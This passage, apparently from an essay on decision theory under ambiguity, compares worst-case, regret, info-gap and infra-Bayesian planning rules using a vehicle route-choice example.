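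Their theorem also shows that a person's preferences determine the set uniquely, so an observer could work out the set from enough of the person's choices. But an engineer who has seen ten valleys must first build a set from the data and then use it to choose, and the theorem doesn't help with the first step. The way the engineer builds the set can change the choice. If two of the ten valleys had soft floors, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of a soft floor has an upper end of 56 per cent. The worst expected time for scouting is then 9.2 hours, so the planner scouts. If the interval is widened to cover 100 uncertain transitions at once, its upper end rises to 77 per cent and the worst expected time to 10.1 hours. The planner then takes the ridge, although the evidence about this valley is the same.

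Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. Their 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggests that people make these mistakes by applying a habit of caution from everyday life to an urn that nobody can manipulate. The habit works well in everyday life because the people who offer bets often know more than we do or can change the odds, as when someone sells a used car.

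As with the urn, no opponent controls how soft the valley floor is. But a planner that compares thousands of routes tends to pick those whose times the model underestimates, so its search has some of the effect of an opponent. This is a reason for caution that doesn't apply to the urn. It is not a decisive reason for worst-case planning, because a planner with a defensible prior can correct the forecasts and then minimise the average travel time.

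### Free information that makes the plan worse

Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise a stronger objection about decisions made in stages. Suppose a person pays a small fee for a bet that wins if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the person learns this and then chooses whether to bet on black or on red. Beforehand, the best plan under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is to bet on red, because red and yellow together cover exactly 80 balls. But once the person learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black lies between 1/3 and 1, and that of red between 0 and 2/3, so the person now prefers black. The person has then paid a fee for a bet on "black or yellow" that was available for free. Someone who foresees the switch may avoid it by refusing to learn whether the ball is yellow.

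The same thing can happen at the fork. Suppose long records put the probability of soft ground at 0.2, and a free sensor reports whether the valley floor is firm or soft. The sensor's wires may be crossed, which would make every reading wrong, and the probability of this is unknown. Without the sensor, the planner takes the valley, which has an expected time of 8.8 hours. If the sensor reads "firm", the floor is firm with correct wiring and soft with crossed wiring. The valley's worst expected time is now 20 hours, so the planner takes the ridge. A reading of "soft" leads to the same choice for the same reason. The vehicle therefore takes 10 hours whatever the reading, although ignoring the sensor would have given an average of 8.8 hours with either wiring.

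Minimising worst-case regret doesn't help. After either sensor reading, the worst regret is 10 hours for the valley and 4 for the ridge, so this rule always picks the ridge. A planner that assigns a single probability to crossed wires avoids the problem. If that probability is 0.5, it ignores the sensor. If it is 0.2, it treats the sensor like a scout who is 80 per cent accurate, which saves 0.96 hours on average.

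Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing information in such cases is a trade-off. A planner can have any two of the following: a full range of attitudes to ambiguity (the economists' term for uncertainty without agreed probabilities), consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. Someone who gives up dynamic consistency gains information by looking, but loses the ability to commit to a plan. If they could commit, information would never do harm, because they could plan to ignore it. Siniscalchi accepts that people who fail to foresee that they will change plans are not acting rationally, but sees nothing irrational in those who foresee it and refuse to look.

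Part of this defence is weaker for engineers. Siniscalchi takes a person's preferences as given once the person has had a chance to reconsider them. An engineer choosing a rule for a vehicle has no such preferences to respect, and can count the lost 1.2 hours against the rule. But the point about commitment applies well to engineers, because they can compute a complete policy before departure and have the vehicle follow it. The policy "take the valley whatever the sensor reads" keeps the average at 8.8 hours. The problem arises when the vehicle updates each model separately along the way and plans for the worst case again.

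Committing to a plan also has odd consequences. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed updating beliefs in whatever way keeps the original plan optimal. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply this rule to a person who can pay to add a prize of 10 if the ball is yellow. If the price is 3, the person pays and, on learning that the ball isn't yellow, bets on red. If the price is 4, the person doesn't pay and bets on black. The remaining choice is the same in both cases, so the bet depends on money already spent. Siniscalchi shares some of the misgivings about this approach, but answers that its purpose is to let the past matter.

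A rectangular uncertainty set also restores consistency, but it can discard evidence. In the sensor example, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one allows the probability of soft ground to be anything from 0 to 1. The planner then takes the ridge from the start, and the long records that established the 0.2 have no effect on its choice.

Two other replies question what the objection shows. Hill's *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (2020) argues that when dynamic consistency refers to the contingencies people actually plan for, they turn down information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected to receive. Nehring's *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009) agrees that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices, but proposes that a rational person should aim for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that a robust choice can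 legitimately depend on its context.

### Regret depends on the other options

Savage himself proposed minimising worst-case regret in 1951. The rule's main attraction is that it needs no probabilities but still counts the time a cautious choice can waste. It doesn't explain Ellsberg's choices, because the worst regret is the same for both bets in each pair. The worst case for a bet on black is that there are 80 red balls, and for a bet on red it is that there are none. In either case, the average payoff is 3.3 lower than the other bet's.

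The objection to regret is that adding an option can change the planner's choice even if the planner doesn't take it. In the earlier case of a 14-hour ridge and no scouting, the planner takes the valley because its worst regret is 6 hours and the ridge's is 8. Now suppose a boat becomes available. It takes 9 hours when the valley floor is soft, because the river is then high, and 40 hours otherwise, because the river is low. On soft ground, the valley route takes 11 hours longer than the boat, so the valley's worst regret rises to 11. The ridge's is still 8 and the boat's is 34, so the planner switches from the valley to the ridge.

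Nehring's view that choice can depend on context offers some defence of regret, since the boat does increase the time a wrong choice can waste. But the planner's answer now depends on how complete the list of options is. Before using regret, an engineer should at least remove options the vehicle could not take.

### Info-gap and how wrong the model can be

Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for cases in which nobody can justify the probabilities. His lecture *The Optimizer's Curse* objects to Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction with the question "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions. Ben-Haim's planner sets a target that would be good enough. It then picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the model before missing the target. For a plan $x$ and a target of $T$ hours, the robustness is

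$$\hat h(x,T) = \max\Big\{h : \max_{m \in M(h)} \text{cost}(x,m) \le T\Big\},$$

where $M(h)$ contains every model within distance $h$ of the nominal one. A robust planner chooses the size of the set and minimises the worst cost. An info-gap planner instead chooses the acceptable cost and maximises the size of the set.

If a forecast can be wrong by up to $h$ times some error scale $s$, a plan's robustness for a target time $T$ is $(T - \text{forecast})/s$. The earlier Bayesian correction used a forecast of 6 hours with an error of 3 for the valley, and 10 hours with an error of 0.5 for the ridge. With a target of 10.5 hours, the valley's robustness is 1.5 and the ridge's is 1, but with a target of 12 hours, the valley's is 2 and the ridge's is 4. A planner that maximizes robustness switches from the valley to the ridge when the target rises above 10.8 hours. A plan has no robustness if the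 target equals its forecast, which is a reason not to promise the forecast time.

We can include scouting by defining $h$ as the largest probability of soft ground at which the expected time still meets the target. The nominal probability is zero.

| Target | Valley | Ridge | Scout first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 0.07 | Misses the target | 0 |
| 9 hours | 0.21 | Misses the target | 0.50 |
| 10 hours | 0.29 | Any probability | 0.75 |

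The planner takes the valley if the target is below 7.4 hours, scouts if it is between 7.4 and 10, and takes the ridge if it is 10 or more. Under this rule, arriving early has no value. With 10 hours available, the planner takes the ridge even if scouting would almost certainly get the vehicle there in 7. That makes sense for a delivery with a deadline, but not for a trip where each hour saved matters. Ben-Haim has a companion rule for planners who want a chance of an exceptionally good result.

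The rule can also explain Ellsberg's choices. Suppose the person assumes equal numbers of red and yellow balls, 40 of each, and wants an average payoff of at least 3. Betting on black meets that target for every mix of red and yellow, but betting on red misses it if there are fewer than 36 red balls.

Ben-Haim also presents a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the plan with the greatest robustness has the greatest probability of meeting the target. He concludes that a planner can maximise this probability without knowing the distributions. This holds, for example, when every route's error, divided by its own scale $s$, follows the same distribution, because a larger $(T - \text{forecast})/s$ then always means a higher probability of success. But the planner still has to know the scales. An engineer who took the valley's scale from firm-ground drives would use 0.5 hours instead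 of 3. With a target of 12 hours, the engineer would calculate the valley's robustness as 12 instead of 2 and choose that route.

### A planner smaller than its world

All of these rules compare plans using the models the planner has listed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a planner in the real world cannot have the complete truth on its list. In their example, someone playing a video game could in principle hold the whole game in mind, along with every other game it might be. A robot, however, is part of the world it plans for, so it must be smaller than that world. It has no room for a model of every detail, which would have to include a complete model of the robot itself. The usual assumption that the prior gives the true model some probability, which they call realizability, therefore fails.

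Bayes' rule still gives one guarantee without this assumption. If a planner initially gives a model probability $\pi$, the planner's total prediction error, measured by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is at most $\log(1/\pi)$ greater than that model's. If it starts with equal probabilities on 100 models, its total error is at most 4.6 greater than the best model's, however long it runs. But its probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of averages may be far off, and its beliefs may never settle.

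Suppose, for example, that half of all valley floors are soft, but the planner considers only two models, one in which a third are soft and one in which two-thirds are. Each soft floor doubles the odds in favour of the two-thirds model, and each firm floor halves them. After ten more soft floors than firm ones, the odds are about 1,000 to 1. Over a long enough record, surpluses of more than ten occur repeatedly in both directions, so the planner keeps switching from near-certainty in one wrong model to near-certainty in the other.

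The argument shows that a planner's model always lacks some detail, but not that the missing detail affects the choice of road. A planner doesn't need to know the position of every grain of sand, and "soft floors take 20 hours" can be accurate enough. Demski and Garrabrant themselves treat high-level models, with objects such as tables and chairs, as necessary for any such planner. In the case of the crust over mud, the missing detail does matter, and the planner cannot discover it by updating the probabilities of "firm" and "soft".

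Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is meant to work without the assumption that one of the planner's hypotheses describes the world exactly. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One hypothesis might be that crossings take 5 to 7 hours on ground with less than 15 per cent moisture. Its set contains every distribution that fits this description, whatever happens on wetter ground. The true distribution only has to be somewhere in the set, so a short description can cover worlds far too complicated for the planner to model in full. The planner values each policy by its worst expected result in the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If it has several hypotheses, it averages these worst cases, weighting each by how probable it considers the hypothesis.

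The theory also changes how the planner learns, which avoids the problem with the sensor. After one reading arrives, the planner still counts the time its policy would have taken under the other. Suppose the sensor reads "firm", and let $q$ be the probability of crossed wires. Staying with the valley under both readings takes 8.8 hours for every $q$. Switching to the ridge after "firm", and keeping the valley after "soft", takes $12 - 5.2q$ hours, which is 12 in the worst case. The planner therefore stays with the valley. This gives up consequentialism, because the decision depends on a reading that did not occur.

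The true distribution still has to be in one of the sets. A hypothesis with no claims about the valley allows for the crust, but it also allows for every other disaster, so its worst case is as bad as possible and the planner stays away. Stronger claims about the valley give the planner a reason to enter, but they may be false. Infra-Bayesianism makes it possible to state limited knowledge honestly, but somebody still has to decide which partial claims to trust.

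John Wentworth offers more informal advice in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022). When surprises are certain, he recommends working on "robust bottlenecks", problems that many different plans would have to solve. In his example, someone who wants to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, when nobody knows the steps, should find ways to build prototypes quickly and to measure electric fields inside materials, because almost any successful approach would need both. He treats a plan as a prediction of how things might go, and work on bottlenecks remains useful even if that prediction is wrong.

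For the vehicle, such steps might include carrying a winch, enough fuel for 20 hours and a probe that can test ground under a heavy load. These help on firm, soft or crusted ground, and possibly on ground nobody has thought of. Wentworth supports the advice with examples, including his own research, but does not test it against other ways of planning. The advice applies mainly before the vehicle reaches the fork, because the two roads have few steps in common after that.

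### Picking a rule from four facts

The planner should first compare the options over the whole range of plausible probabilities. If one option is best throughout, the planner can take it without choosing a rule. Otherwise it has to choose one, and although no rule does best on every test, it can narrow the choice by checking four facts in order.

1. Can a mistake be undone? If an option could end all future trips, the planner needs to put a figure on that loss and include it in every comparison. If nobody can put a limit on the probability of such a loss, the planner should drop the option unless someone can test the ground or knows it well.
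2. Can anyone look first? The planner should compare the cost of looking with the expected saving at several plausible probabilities. It should not use the worst outcome for this decision, because that rule would refuse an hour of scouting at any probability. The look also has to distinguish between the dangers that matter. A scout on foot can't detect the crust, but a loaded probe might.
3. Will the trip be repeated? If nobody can scout but the vehicle can turn back, the first crossing can take the place of scouting. With ten trips to make over the same floor, one trial is worthwhile up to a probability of 0.8.
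4. How good are the probabilities? For a single trip, the answer points to one of the rules in this table.

| Evidence about the floor | Quantity to minimise | With scouting | Without scouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 soft floors in 1,000 comparable valleys | Expected time | Scout | Valley |
| 2 soft floors in 10 comparable valleys | Worst expected time over the 95 per cent interval | Scout | Ridge |
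| No comparable valleys | Worst regret | Scout | Ridge |

With 1,000 comparable valleys, uncertainty about the probability is too small to change the choice of road, and averaging uses all the data. With ten, the interval is wide enough to matter but still rules out the most extreme probabilities. With none, any interval would be a guess. Comparing regret at least weighs the hours that could be lost to too much caution against those that could be lost to too much boldness, as long as the list of options is realistic.

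The purpose of the trip can justify a different rule from the one in the table. If only a deadline matters, the planner can use info-gap, or a chance constraint if it has good probabilities. If very late arrivals do disproportionate harm, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is better than the plain average. If the vehicle will cross many different valleys, each time with data from about ten comparable valley floors, the average is reasonable despite the small sample. In the earlier calculation, its possible savings were much larger than its possible losses.
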